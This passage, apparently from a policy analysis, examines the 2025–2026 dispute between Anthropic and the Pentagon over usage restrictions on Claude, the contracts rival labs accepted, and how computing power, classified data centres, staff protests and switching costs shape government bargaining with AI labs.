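Anthropic dates the dispute to September 2025, when it and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause letting the government use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but insisted on two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In a fully autonomous weapon, Claude would identify a target, decide that it met the criteria for attack and launch the strike.

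Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft wording from 4 December. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting that day that the Pentagon could call the company in real time for an exception to one of the bans. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Anthropic denied wanting such a role and proposed contract language that disclaimed any veto. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operations beyond the usage policy. Still, if the call worked as Michael described, an officer who needed an exception during an attack would have had to wait for the company to answer.

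On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. Because a concession to Anthropic would now break a published rule, the Pentagon's position became more credible and harder to abandon. Amodei also made his position more public that month, in a long essay calling for a hard line against abuses of AI within democracies. On 15 January he emailed Michael detailed proposals, which he said were based on Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

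Amodei and Hegseth met in Washington on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are inconsistent, since one implies that Claude is a danger and the other that it is essential, but both put pressure on Anthropic to accept.

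Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The president announced his ban at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, and Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later. The emails continued, and on 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

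The best case for the Pentagon is that a commander has to know before an operation whether a tool will work, and that elected officials, not suppliers, answer for how the military uses it. Officials told Axios that Anthropic's two exceptions left too many grey areas to be workable (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*). Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that backs the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses. Even a Lawfare article that found serious legal problems with the designation granted that there were concerns about the reliability of Claude's vendor.

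Anthropic's best case is that it was warning a customer about the limits of Anthropic's product. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where an error could kill American troops or civilians. On surveillance, it argued that lawmakers did not anticipate what AI can do with large amounts of data about Americans, and that Claude might collect more than its user intended. The Pentagon had known of the restrictions for more than a year, and had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force. Amodei said he knew of no operation that the restrictions had obstructed. Anthropic also told the appeals court that the Pentagon had never said it intended to use Claude for either purpose.

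A supplier's objection to autonomous weapons is stronger than its objection to surveillance, because the first rests on test results and could lapse as models improve. The objection to surveillance is largely a view about what the law should forbid. A company may refuse such work, but it has no special authority on that question. In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy sharply criticises the Pentagon's conduct, but she thinks Congress, rather than a company's terms of service, should set the limits on AI in war and surveillance.

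If the Pentagon really had no plans for either use, the restrictions would have had little practical effect. It may have cared more about the precedent they would set, since it was demanding that four labs at once allow use for "all lawful purposes".

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

By mid-February 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to remove their safeguards for the military's unclassified systems, according to Axios. A senior official was confident they would accept the same standard for classified work, but a person familiar with the talks said much was still undecided.

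OpenAI is the only one of the three with public contract papers for classified networks. It says its signed agreement forbids the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions. Those limits appear to cover everything Anthropic had asked for. However, the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the 27 February amendment, which The Intercept obtained. The public therefore cannot tell who monitors the system, or whether OpenAI's limits apply to uses that the Pentagon considers lawful. Amodei, who leads a rival company and is not a neutral judge of the deal, called the reported safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press.

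An updated contract, numbered P00003, contains a request for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept, a separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded version of P00003. OpenAI says P00003 was an early draft from the Pentagon, that it rejected the language, and that the final agreement omits it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that P00003 was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours.

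It is therefore unclear what OpenAI signed, but by its own account the Pentagon did ask for refusals to be minimised. The request matters because refusals are the one restriction that works on a classified network without the lab's involvement. A lab that agreed to it would have only its written terms and any oversight it had negotiated.

Much less is known about Google and xAI. The Intercept found no oversight section in their papers, but the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks, which may contain one. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumes, without citing a contract, that the other seven companies in the May 2026 agreements accepted OpenAI's terms. Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reports that one unnamed company said its agreement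 required human oversight in certain situations. At least one contract may therefore contain more than the announced phrase, "lawful operational use", suggests.

### Whether a written limit binds

A clause that forbids only illegal surveillance adds little to the law, and the Pentagon's own lawyers are the first to decide what the law allows. Axios notes that the Pentagon can already collect large amounts of personal information, from social media posts to concealed-carry permits. A language model could combine such records into profiles of millions of people, perhaps without breaking any existing rule. A ban that applied even to lawful surveillance would restrict the Pentagon more, but somebody would have to define what it covers. If an analyst searches a million people's records to find ten suspects, readers of the contract may disagree about whether that is mass surveillance or a narrow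 search. If the Pentagon alone settles such cases, the ban may forbid very little.

Enforcement also depends on detection. Suppose a forbidden use is worth 15 to an agency, and the agency would lose 50 if the lab found out and ended the contract. An agency that considered only its own gain would obey the ban if the chance of discovery were above 30%. On a network the lab cannot see, the chance may be well below that. The agency would also lose less than 50 if it had a good replacement, so the deterrent weakens as substitutes improve.

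The only remedy Duffy finds in OpenAI's deal is ending the contract. OpenAI said it could terminate if the government broke the terms, adding, "We don't expect that to happen." Termination would not remove an installed model. Anthropic's experience also suggests that a lab prepared to walk away may face penalties far larger than the lost contract. A lab could in principle sue for breach, but it would need evidence from a classified system.

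Written limits still have some force, because the customer's own staff help enforce them. Military lawyers and contracting officers apply contract terms as part of their jobs, an integrator may refuse to build something its licence forbids, and a whistleblower can point to a specific broken promise. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is evidence of this, because the Pentagon gave up the only frontier model on its classified networks rather than sign the two exceptions, even though Anthropic could neither see nor block a forbidden use. Officials may have been defending a principle, but they may also have expected their own people to obey the contract.

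## Computing power: who owns the machines the models run on

A model is useful only where there are computers to run it. A few cloud and technology companies own most of those computers and rent them to both the labs and the government.

### Training a model and running it

To train a model, a lab connects thousands of specialised chips and uses them to process enormous quantities of data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's parameters. Once training ends, the lab can copy the finished parameters. Running the model means using those parameters to answer requests. Each request takes computing, so the cost grows with use and continues as long as anyone uses the model. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its computing about evenly in 2025 between research, including training, and serving customers.

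A lab has bargaining power because a customer who wants a better model has to wait for the lab to train one. But the model also has to run on machines that the customer's data is allowed to enter, which gives power to whoever owns those machines. A bank can use almost any large data centre, but the CIA's secret material has to stay in a classified one. A lab with an excellent model may therefore be unable to supply it to the CIA without access to a classified data centre.

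The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), first published in the New York Times, reports that the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies on classified networks could not properly test or use the newest versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Those versions need Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and the classified data centres did not have enough of them.

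### How much each side has

Epoch AI compares fleets of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. A chip that can do twice as many low-precision operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as two. The conversion is rough, because a chip's usefulness also depends on the task. The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025, with the ranges it considers 90% likely.

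| Lab | Computing in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware their models run on. They mostly rent it from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). Anthropic and Google also rent from SpaceX, so Anthropic depends in part on the owner of a rival lab. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

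The US government's machines are much smaller than those the frontier labs use. Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is the first large computer added for the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's programme to apply AI to science. OLCF, the facility that operates it, lists more than 4,000 AMD chips with a total of 20 exaFLOPS (20 billion billion operations a second) for training. That is about 10,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of what Anthropic used in December 2025. Only half of Lux's hours go to the Genesis Mission, and the rest go to paying partners and AMD, which helped fund the machine.

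*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the share of AI supercomputing power in its dataset owned by public bodies, including universities, fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025. In March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the performance of Colossus, xAI's largest machine. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing power. It probably overstates the public share, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do.

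These comparisons leave out the computing power that agencies rent. Nobody has published a total for the computing power in classified clouds, where much of the most sensitive work takes place.

### The shortage of classified data centres

The agencies run their classified models mainly on AWS. Its classified data centres are physically separate from its commercial ones and have stricter security rules, so AWS cannot simply assign spare commercial halls to secret work. Grace Blackwell chips also need liquid cooling and a lot of electricity, which many older buildings cannot provide.

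A new system also needs formal permission to operate and to connect to a military network. DefenseScoop reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, named these permissions and a lack of computing capacity among the "bureaucratic roadblocks" he wanted to remove. The most sensitive systems must meet Impact Level 7, which is stricter than the level Claude's first classified service met.

There is no standard figure for how long this takes. Officials told the New York Times only to expect a significant delay, even if the money came at once. One indication is that OpenAI, Google and xAI had won their Pentagon prototype awards by mid-July 2025, but seven months later none had a model on the classified networks. Negotiations and technical preparation may explain part of that time. Still, a supplier with an approved place to run its model can be many months ahead of an equally good competitor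 without one.

A cloud company can therefore have leverage over both the lab and the agency. Suppose a deal to use the lab's model would produce a gain of 50, but only one cloud company has an approved data centre that can run it. The deal is impossible without all three parties, so an equal split gives each about 17. If a second cloud company could host the model equally well, competition would push the host's share towards zero, and the lab and the agency would get nearly 25 each.

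The agency's position may be worse than this example suggests, because a substitute model might need the same host. An agency can buy from four competing labs and still depend on one data centre. Toh and Mullins describe a similar problem with military software, where reliance on a single vendor has sometimes made it hard for the armed forces to switch to a better or more secure platform.

Cloud companies also influence what a lab earns. When a cloud company resells a lab's model to its customers, the lab may be unable to use the computers running it for other work, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Anthropic counts all the money from these sales as revenue, but pays for the computing and gives the cloud company a share. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of the money as revenue and did not pay for the computing.

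There is no public evidence that AWS has used its position to influence what the military may do with a model. It earns hosting fees whichever lab wins the contract, and it needs the government's approval for every classified site. It probably has the most leverage over prices and over which models get scarce chips first.

That leverage may decline as more hosts appear. In July 2026 CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and the defence contractor Leidos announced a cloud in accredited data centres for intelligence and defence customers (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). AWS had made its own offer a month earlier, which included up to $1 billion in credits for intelligence agencies (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). Credits make AWS cheaper for now, but an agency that uses them to build more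 systems on AWS will find it harder to leave.

The government can also offer land. In November 2026 the Pentagon invited companies to build power plants and data centres at nine military sites, according to ServerNews' *ЦОД с боеприпасами* (2026). The plants must be able to supply power for 14 days if the public grid fails. Myers (2026) reported in *The Army wants to build a better data center* that the Army had received 200 proposals from industry and was going ahead with data centres by June. A company that builds on a base gains a site, but the government is then its landlord as well as its customer and security regulator.

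### How scarce chips change the bargain

When chips are scarce, a lab that serves an agency has fewer left to serve companies or train its next model. Anthropic had so little spare capacity in 2026 that Claude had outages, and the company at times rationed use at peak hours.

In the invented example used earlier, serving the agency costs the lab 10 and the agreed price is 35. Suppose a chip shortage raises what the lab and each of its competitors could earn elsewhere by 10. The lowest price the lab would accept rises from 10 to 20, and the highest the agency would pay rises from 60 to 70, so the agreed price rises to 45. The lab gains no leverage, because the whole increase covers the income it gives up by serving the agency. If the lab were short of chips but its rivals were not, it would bear half the extra cost.

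This applies only until the chips are installed in a classified data centre. After that they cannot easily serve anyone else, so their owner depends on one customer, much like the owner of a printing press with only one newspaper on the site. A cloud company that foresees this will want a long contract or money in advance. The White House approved $9 billion for the spy agencies' chips, though Congress had yet to grant it in May 2026. That money can be seen partly as payment for taking the risk. The administration was also moving $800 million from other uses to buy capacity sooner.

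The shortage also affected which lab the NSA could use. Anthropic's Mythos model runs best on the newest chips but can run on the previous generation. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the NSA to keep using it to get around the shortage, even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Officials said in May that the two sides were completing a contract that left out the phrase "any lawful use" and kept the model away from Americans' data. The White House wanted other companies to accept the same arrangement.

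The hardware clearly helped Anthropic, but it was probably not the only reason for those terms. Mythos was also unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which is valuable to the NSA. And the government gave up little with the concession, since the law already restricts the NSA's collection of information about Americans.

### Long commitments make a lab need revenue

Labs sign contracts lasting years to secure enough computers. In early November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. An amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half the total is due after 2030.

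Anthropic could still avoid some of these payments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion was conditional or came with a right to terminate. The other roughly $680 billion is harder to avoid.

Fixed bills make losing customers more dangerous. Suppose a lab has revenue of $80 billion a year and computing bills of $70.7 billion that it cannot cancel, leaving $9.3 billion for salaries and everything else. If a dispute with the government drove away a tenth of its business, it would have $1.3 billion left. If its computing bills fell in proportion to its sales, it would have about $8.4 billion left.

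The Pentagon's own orders matter little at this scale. Anthropic's prototype agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, which would cover about half a day of the computing the lab must now pay for. The danger to the lab comes from government action that affects its other customers.

How much a long commitment to computing capacity weakens a lab's bargaining position depends heavily on the market for chips. While chips are scarce, a lab that loses customers can try to rent out its spare capacity, as SpaceX already does, to recover part of the bill. In a glut, it would have to pay for machines that nobody else wants. The commitment therefore does the most damage when demand falls, which is also when the lab has the fewest other buyers. For now, investors seem willing to pay. According to an August 2026 case study listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, finance was unlikely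 to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres. This would make it less dependent on cloud companies, but it would have more buildings and equipment to pay for, regardless of its sales.

### Could the government build its own model?

The US government could afford the hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the hardware in Colossus cost about $7 billion as of March 2025, less than the spy agencies' $9 billion request. The cost of the leading machines had been rising 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the hardware in a leading machine would cost about $20 billion by late 2026, not counting the building or power plant.

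A single training run needs only part of such a machine. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company machines had about ten times the performance that the largest runs required. At that ratio, a record run in early 2025 would have occupied about $700 million of hardware for several months, and one in late 2026 about $2 billion. But these figures cover only the final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other research rather than final runs, and a government starting from nothing would probably need more experiments than an experienced lab. It would also have to compete with the labs to hire researchers.

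The public machines of 2026 could produce only a modest general model. Epoch AI says that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could train dozens of models at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Lux has about 1% of that capacity, so one such training run would probably occupy the whole machine for a few months. Better training methods would make the result stronger than GPT-4, but it would still be far behind what the labs sell now.

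The Department of Energy has larger plans. ALCF's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* announced Solstice, a machine at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. That would be around 230,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what Colossus had in early 2025. The project was still at an early stage in July 2026. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that Argonne also asked industry that month how to finance a national AI centre of 100,000 chips, which it said would need at least $6 billion of private investment in the first 18 months. Investors could reserve some of the capacity, so the government might not control all of a machine on its own land.

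If Solstice opened in 2028, a competent team could use it to repeat the largest training runs of 2025. Its model would be about three years behind the frontier in computing power, though perhaps less in ability if the team used newer methods. A bigger budget would change this rough estimate. A government model trained on secret data might beat commercial ones at a narrow task, such as analysing one kind of radar signal.

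No public programme has the goal of matching the frontier labs. The Genesis Mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*), and it spread its first year's work over 297 projects. Lux's security controls do not cover classified data. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, plans two new supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision (NNSA (2026)), but has not presented them as a way to replace commercial language models.

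The Pentagon is adapting the labs' models instead. Vincent described early use of "military-tuned" versions in September 2026. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 5 June, lets agencies develop AI themselves where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. It also orders a plan for more secure computing and calls for the Genesis Mission to work on national security. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief data scientist at the NSA, doubts that this makes the government independent of the labs. In Nguyen and Horowitz (2026), *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he describes the government as a customer of a technology it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

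### Running an open-weight model instead

A government that uses an open-weight model does not have to train its own. It downloads parameters that somebody else paid to produce, adapts them if necessary, and needs only enough machines to answer its own users' requests. A few hundred chips may be enough for a small agency, whereas a frontier training run takes tens of thousands. The government has to wait for somebody to publish a new version to get improvements.

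A government that runs an open-weight model on a rented classified cloud removes the lab's leverage but not the cloud company's. If it owns the machines too, no cloud company can raise the rent or give another customer priority. The government still has to buy chips, find electricity and approve the site, and it becomes responsible for repairs and security updates that a supplier would otherwise handle.

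The size of the model matters too, because a large open-weight model can need the same scarce chips as a commercial one. On a classified network with older hardware, a somewhat weaker model that fits the machines may be more useful than a stronger one that is too large for them. A government can also use an open-weight model in negotiations before replacing a lab's model with it. If the government already runs the open-weight model for some of its work, the lab has to take seriously the possibility that the rest will move too.

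## Talent: scarce engineers and staff who object

A lab with enough money and chips still needs people who know how to train a frontier model, and some of those people object to military work. Governments need similar experts to test what they buy, but struggle to hire and keep them.

### Google and Project Maven in 2018

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract for Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Google worked through a contractor, ECS Federal, and most of its staff learned of the project only when journalists revealed it in March 2018. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract, and at least a dozen resigned, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company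 would let the contract lapse in March 2019.

Google gave up little current income. The Intercept (2018) reported that its executives had described Maven as a $9 million contract but expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Greene did not promise to avoid other military AI. But the protest had wider effects. Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and later that year dropped its bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion.

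The Pentagon kept Maven going. Palantir quickly took over Google's contract, and Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a computer-vision company, also worked on the project, according to Toh and Mullins. Google's staff had changed what the company would sell, but the Pentagon could still buy similar work elsewhere.

### The protests of 2026

Staff protested again when the Pentagon demanded "all lawful purposes" clauses. In late February, nearly 50 OpenAI employees and 175 Google employees published a letter urging their leaders to refuse, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. On 9 March, more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, filed a court brief in support of Anthropic (Zeff 2026, *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*).

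On 27 April more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to turn down classified military work (AFP, *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*, 2026). Google signed a deal for such work at 4 p.m. the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

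The staff did not get binding limits either. The contract includes a statement that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who said the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect those limits. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, also said that Google must remove technical safeguards if they block a lawful use.

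A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that since 2018 layoffs had weakened tech workers, and Google had closed its internal social network and many of the mailing lists that staff once used to organise. By early May, about 1,000 people had signed the letter to management, a quarter of the Maven total, even though the company had grown. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal, because Google had never announced it internally. Managers could still have read the low number of signatures as a sign that most staff accepted military work or did not feel strongly about it.

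The product was also different. Maven needed engineers to build something for the military, so they could refuse to work on it. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted the general model that Google sells to everyone, so an engineer who makes Gemini better at coding also improves the military's version.

Refusing had also become riskier. Suppose a contract would earn a lab 15 above its costs, but staff departures over it would cost the lab 20. Signing would leave the lab 5 worse off, so it does better to refuse. If the government would also impose a penalty worth 30 for refusing, the lab does better by 25 if it signs, even though its staff object just as strongly. By April, Google had seen what happened to Anthropic, and several rivals had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

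### Would a few famous researchers have more power?

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought that Google would ignore the resignation of 100 ordinary engineers but might listen to a few people it could not replace. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes how he tried to persuade Jeff Dean, who had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean and wrote 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight rules. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, referred him to two senior policy staff, but Turner never received an assessment and resigned in June.

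Turner was a disappointed participant, and his account doesn't establish whether his theory was right. He infers from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to leave, but nobody has confirmed this. Dean did leave in August to found a company with colleagues, after Pichai had tried in several meetings to keep them. Pichai's efforts suggest that Google highly values a few individuals. Turner acknowledges that no public information links Dean's departure to the Pentagon deal.

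The brief that Dean signed had some effect on the customer. In March the New York Times, quoted by Turner, reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had left Maven and might back out again. Staff protest can therefore weaken a lab's bargaining position as well as strengthen it. A lab can argue that its staff will not tolerate a clause, but a buyer that believes this will also want a second supplier.

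Other signs suggest that staff still have some power. After OpenAI's Pentagon deal led to dissent among employees, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation, chief executive Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The boycott may have mattered more than the dissent. The Next Web reported that Google also withdrew in February from a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review. The review may reflect concerns that staff had raised since Maven, but there is no direct evidence that protest caused the withdrawal.

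Staff power appears weaker than in 2018. It is probably greatest over specialised weapons work and details of wording that managers do not care much about. Staff at one lab have little chance of stopping the sale of a general model when other labs already sell theirs on the same terms.

A union could change this somewhat. On 12 November two British unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot at DeepMind, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The union would represent about 1,000 staff according to Bot Mutiny, or 1,200 according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026). Steinhorn reports that the organisers want employees to have the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. That right would have protected engineers assigned to Maven, but it would do less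 for people who work on Gemini unless the agreement also covered what Google may sell.

Resignations have continued. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on making electricity grids more efficient, left in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese 2026), her case helped force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff. The reversal gives outsiders, including the Pentagon when it assesses Google as a supplier, a better chance of learning about future objections.

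### The Pentagon's shortage of experts

The Pentagon set up its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022 by merging several technology teams. Three permanent chiefs left between early 2024 and December 2025. In spring 2025 the office also lost the officials who led its work on analytics, acquisitions and command systems, along with the head of the Defense Digital Service and her team. One official told DefenseScoop that the organisation was "clearly in crisis" (*CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart*). Some people left through the administration's programme of staff cuts, and others chose to go.

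Emil Michael, whose department took control of the office in August 2025, gave a different reason for the losses. He said good people had left because the office was not turning its work into usable capability, and that replacing them was hard because "there's a lot of money to be made in private industry" (DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* (2025)). The main federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 in 2025. Labs can also offer shares, which may make an employee rich if the company goes public. Even Google, which offered large retention bonuses, lost researchers to labs that had not yet gone public.

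The shortage extends to the people who check AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the government's audit office, GAO, describes a Pentagon division meant to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. The division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, when the talks with Anthropic failed, and the Pentagon's main council for coordinating such work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 (Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026)). The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI at the time. Other parts of the military have their own testers, so the vacancies do not mean that nobody was checking.

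The office's leaders dispute that it has declined. Andrew Mapes, its acting deputy chief, said in May 2026 that the reorganisation had helped it move much more quickly (Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026*, 2026). He may well be right about speed, since an office can buy and distribute commercial models faster when fewer people examine them, but it then knows less about what it has bought.

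### Why a buyer needs its own experts

To judge its fallback, an agency has to test the best substitute on its own tasks, have people who know the work grade the answers, and estimate how long it would take to rebuild software and retrain users. Public benchmarks help little because they do not include the agency's secret data or particular systems.

Suppose the agency's current model costs 10 to supply and switching would cost the agency 20. The substitute may be nearly as good, with a capability gap of 5, or much worse, with a gap of 30. The agency should pay at most 35 for its current model if the gap is 5, and at most 60 if it is 30. An agency that can't tell which gap it faces might set its limit at the average, 47.5. If the gap is actually 5, the lab can exploit this limit by charging 45, which the agency would accept even though switching would leave it 10 better off. If the gap is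 30, the agency would reject a price of 50, and both sides would lose because the model is worth 60 to it.

An agency without its own experts has to ask outsiders how hard it would be to switch suppliers, and most of the people who know have something to sell. The current supplier has a reason to exaggerate the difficulty, and a rival has a reason to understate it. An integrator will favour whichever arrangement keeps its own software in place.

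The US Army has tried to bring in expertise by commissioning technology executives as part-time officers. In June 2025 it made four of them lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, who held the same post at Meta; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 also ordered the creation of a reserve of experts from outside government, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

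These people know things that the Army would otherwise struggle to learn, and a few days of their advice could prevent an expensive mistake. But the conflict of interest is serious. Even an executive who stays out of his own company's contracts can influence what the Army thinks it needs, and that can decide which company wins later. He may also own shares in the company, or believe in its approach because he helped design it.

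Experts supplied by a lab can also check the government. In February 2026 OpenAI wanted its own researchers, with security clearances, to track how the military used its models and advise on risks, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). Such researchers could notice breaches of the usage terms that the lab would otherwise miss. They would also be advising the military on a product their employer wants to keep selling to it.

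A government could reduce the conflict by asking experts from competing labs to test each other's claims, but it would still need staff who can tell who is right. Toh and Mullins argue that the Pentagon should accept the upfront cost of rebuilding its own expertise. That cost looks small compared with the contracts. Twenty evaluators at $500,000 a year would cost $10 million, a tenth of the average yearly ceiling on one of the 2025 prototype agreements. Federal pay rules are a bigger obstacle than the cost, because they usually prevent salaries that high.

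### Researchers who change employers

A researcher who joins a rival lab cannot lawfully take code or a model's parameters, but will remember which experiments failed, which kinds of data helped and how to rescue a failing training run. That knowledge can save the new employer months of work and a lot of computing. California, where many of the labs have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor.

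Anthropic's history is probably the best evidence that employees take their know-how with them when they leave a lab. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, and it reached the Pentagon's classified networks before OpenAI did. It also needed billions of dollars and many chips, but its founders could use what they had learned at OpenAI.

Researchers were still moving between labs in 2026. In one week in June, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic (Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Shazeer's knowledge applies directly to a competing language model. Jumper is best known for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, so his move is weaker evidence that methods for training chatbots are spreading.

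These moves did not obviously narrow the leader's lead. Nolan reports that Google had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic by the summer, and that staff left partly out of frustration at this and partly for shares in companies about to go public. They therefore took their knowledge to labs that were already ahead. Dean's new company may spread the same knowledge more widely, if it can get enough computing power to use it.

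Leads in this industry have been short. Google's Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals in late 2025, and within a year Google was trying to catch up again. Staff moving between labs may be part of the reason, but labs also read each other's papers, study each other's products and buy similar chips. One DeepMind engineer blamed Google's fall on its failure to prioritize coding, a reason unrelated to staff departures.

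For a government customer, where researchers move matters more than how many move. If they leave the leading lab for a weaker one, the agency is likely to have a better alternative supplier and therefore a stronger position in its next negotiation. Moves to the leading lab may widen its lead over other labs and make the agency more dependent on it.

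## What replacing a supplier costs: the Pentagon's removal of Claude

A rival lab's model strengthens an agency's bargaining position only to the extent that the agency can practically switch to it. The Pentagon's removal of Claude, which ran from late February to about the start of October 2026, is the most fully documented public example of what switching involves.

### The parts of a switching cost

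Installing the new model is quick. A source close to Palantir said it was "simple to swap out the models", and Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* put the time at minutes. Most of the effort goes into replacing what people have built and learned around the old model.

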